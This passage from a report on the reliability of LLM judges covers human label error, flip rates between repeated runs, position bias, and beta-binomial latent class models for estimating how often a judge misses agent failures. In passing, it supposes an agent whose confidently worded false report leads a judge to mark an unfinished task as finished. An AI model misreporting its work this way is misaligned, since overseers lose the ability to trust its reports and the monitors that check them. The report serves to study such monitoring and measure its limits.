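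Human labels contain mistakes too, and these distort estimates more when failures are rare. Suppose people catch every failure but wrongly mark 1% of successes as failures. If the true failure rate is 2%, about a third of the runs they mark as failures are really successes. A judge with 90% sensitivity will then appear to have 61%, if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for this when the human error rates are known and the judge's and humans' mistakes are independent given the true outcome. That independence is doubtful if a confidently worded false report fools both the judge and the people checking it.

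### How often judges reverse themselves

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs, with a fixed model version and a temperature of zero, to compare a model's answer with a reference answer. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts 4.9% of the time on the Arena-Hard benchmark and 5.3% of the time on AlpacaEval 2. Its verdict changed on only a minority of comparisons, and on those, two runs differed about 40% of the time.

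When run again, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%, depending on the benchmark. These rates may be slightly too low because the cloud service could have returned some stored answers instead of rerunning the judge.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found more instability in two older, smaller judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Each judge compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. The rate exceeded 20% for 28% of the pairs and reached 56% for one. The test was hard because both answers in each pair were good, the temperature was 1 and the order of the answers varied.

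The two studies also define the flip rate differently. If a judge compares the same two answers 10 times and prefers the first 8 times, Yagubyan's flip rate is 20%. Ayyagari counts the share of pairs of verdicts that disagree, which is 36% in this example. Both studies mostly concern comparisons between answers, so a judge that only decides whether a run failed may be more or less stable.

A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluated 21 judges using about 541,000 judgments. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly repeatable, with reliability scores above 0.95, but tended to favour an answer because of its position. Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Repeating a comparison in the same order would not reveal this bias.

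Sensitivity and specificity measured from single verdicts already reflect the judge's inconsistency. If the evaluator switches to a majority vote, they need to measure both again by applying the same voting procedure to the human-labelled runs.

### Asking the same judge again

Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 repeats, on average, to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. But repeating the judgment only recovers the judge's usual verdict. If an agent's wording leads the judge to mark an unfinished task as finished, the judge will probably miss the failure on every repeat. This is why ten ratings in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* carried less information than two independent ones.

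Repeated ratings can still help to estimate the judge's error rates without human labels. A *latent class model* treats the true label of each run as unknown and assumes that failures and successes produce different numbers of flags. If the ratings were independent given the truth, the number of flags would follow a mixture of two binomial distributions, one for failures and one for successes. Zhang and Martinez, who wrote the study, replace these with the beta-binomial distributions used earlier for prompts:

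P(k flags in N ratings) = θ × BB(k; sensitivity, ρ) + (1 − θ) × BB(k; false-alarm rate, ρ)

BB is the beta-binomial probability with the given mean, and ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same run. The model therefore allows for a success that the judge nearly always flags. Estimating ρ as well as the error rates requires at least five ratings per run. It also requires assuming that the judge flags failures more often than successes, because otherwise the model would fit the data equally well with the two groups swapped.

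The independent model gives wrong estimates because correlated ratings are mostly unanimous. When nearly every run gets either zero or ten flags, the model's estimate of the judge's error rate is close to zero, but a judge that is consistently wrong would produce the same pattern.

Zhang and Martinez tested both models on 150 items from VerifyBench, where about half of the answers are correct, and 100 from VerifyBench-Hard, where 24% are. Seven judges with 1 to 32 billion parameters rated each item ten times with each of three prompts, which gave 21 combinations of judge and prompt on each benchmark. A judge misses a failure when it accepts a wrong answer. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the value calculated from human labels.

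| Model | Benchmark | Share of correct answers | Rate of accepting wrong answers | Rate of rejecting correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ratings | VerifyBench | 62% | 0% | 24% |
| Independent ratings | VerifyBench-Hard | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Beta-binomial | VerifyBench | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Beta-binomial | VerifyBench-Hard | 90% | 57% | 67% |

On VerifyBench, the independent model's intervals for the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers were about twelve times narrower than the beta-binomial ones, and they never contained the true value. The beta-binomial intervals contained it far more often, but their average width was 53 percentage points. An interval that wide, such as 10% to 63%, gives an evaluator little information about how often the judge misses failures.

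Most of the beta-binomial model's misses on VerifyBench-Hard came from seven combinations where the judge accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones. All seven used the prompt that withheld the reference answer. The model's basic assumption was false in these cases, and the unlabelled ratings would not have revealed this. In the 35 other combinations across both benchmarks, its intervals contained the rate of accepting wrong answers 31 times and the rate of rejecting correct ones every time.

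Very high correlation makes the intervals unreliable even when the assumption holds. In simulations with ten ratings per item, 95% intervals for the sum of the two error rates contained the true value 95% of the time at ρ = 0.25, but only 88% at 0.5, 56% at 0.75 and 36% at 0.9. These intervals came from a faster, non-Bayesian fit, so the Bayesian version may do somewhat better. None of the tests involved outcomes as rare as the fictional agent's failures. Such rare failures would leave even less information about how many the judge misses.

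A few human labels helped far more than extra ratings could. Labelling 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points where the model's assumption held, and from 27.3 to 4.0 where it didn't. The labelled items were chosen to have nearly the same share of correct answers as the full set, so a random sample would help somewhat less. The labels didn't help the model identify which of the remaining answers were wrong, because that depends on how well the judge distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.
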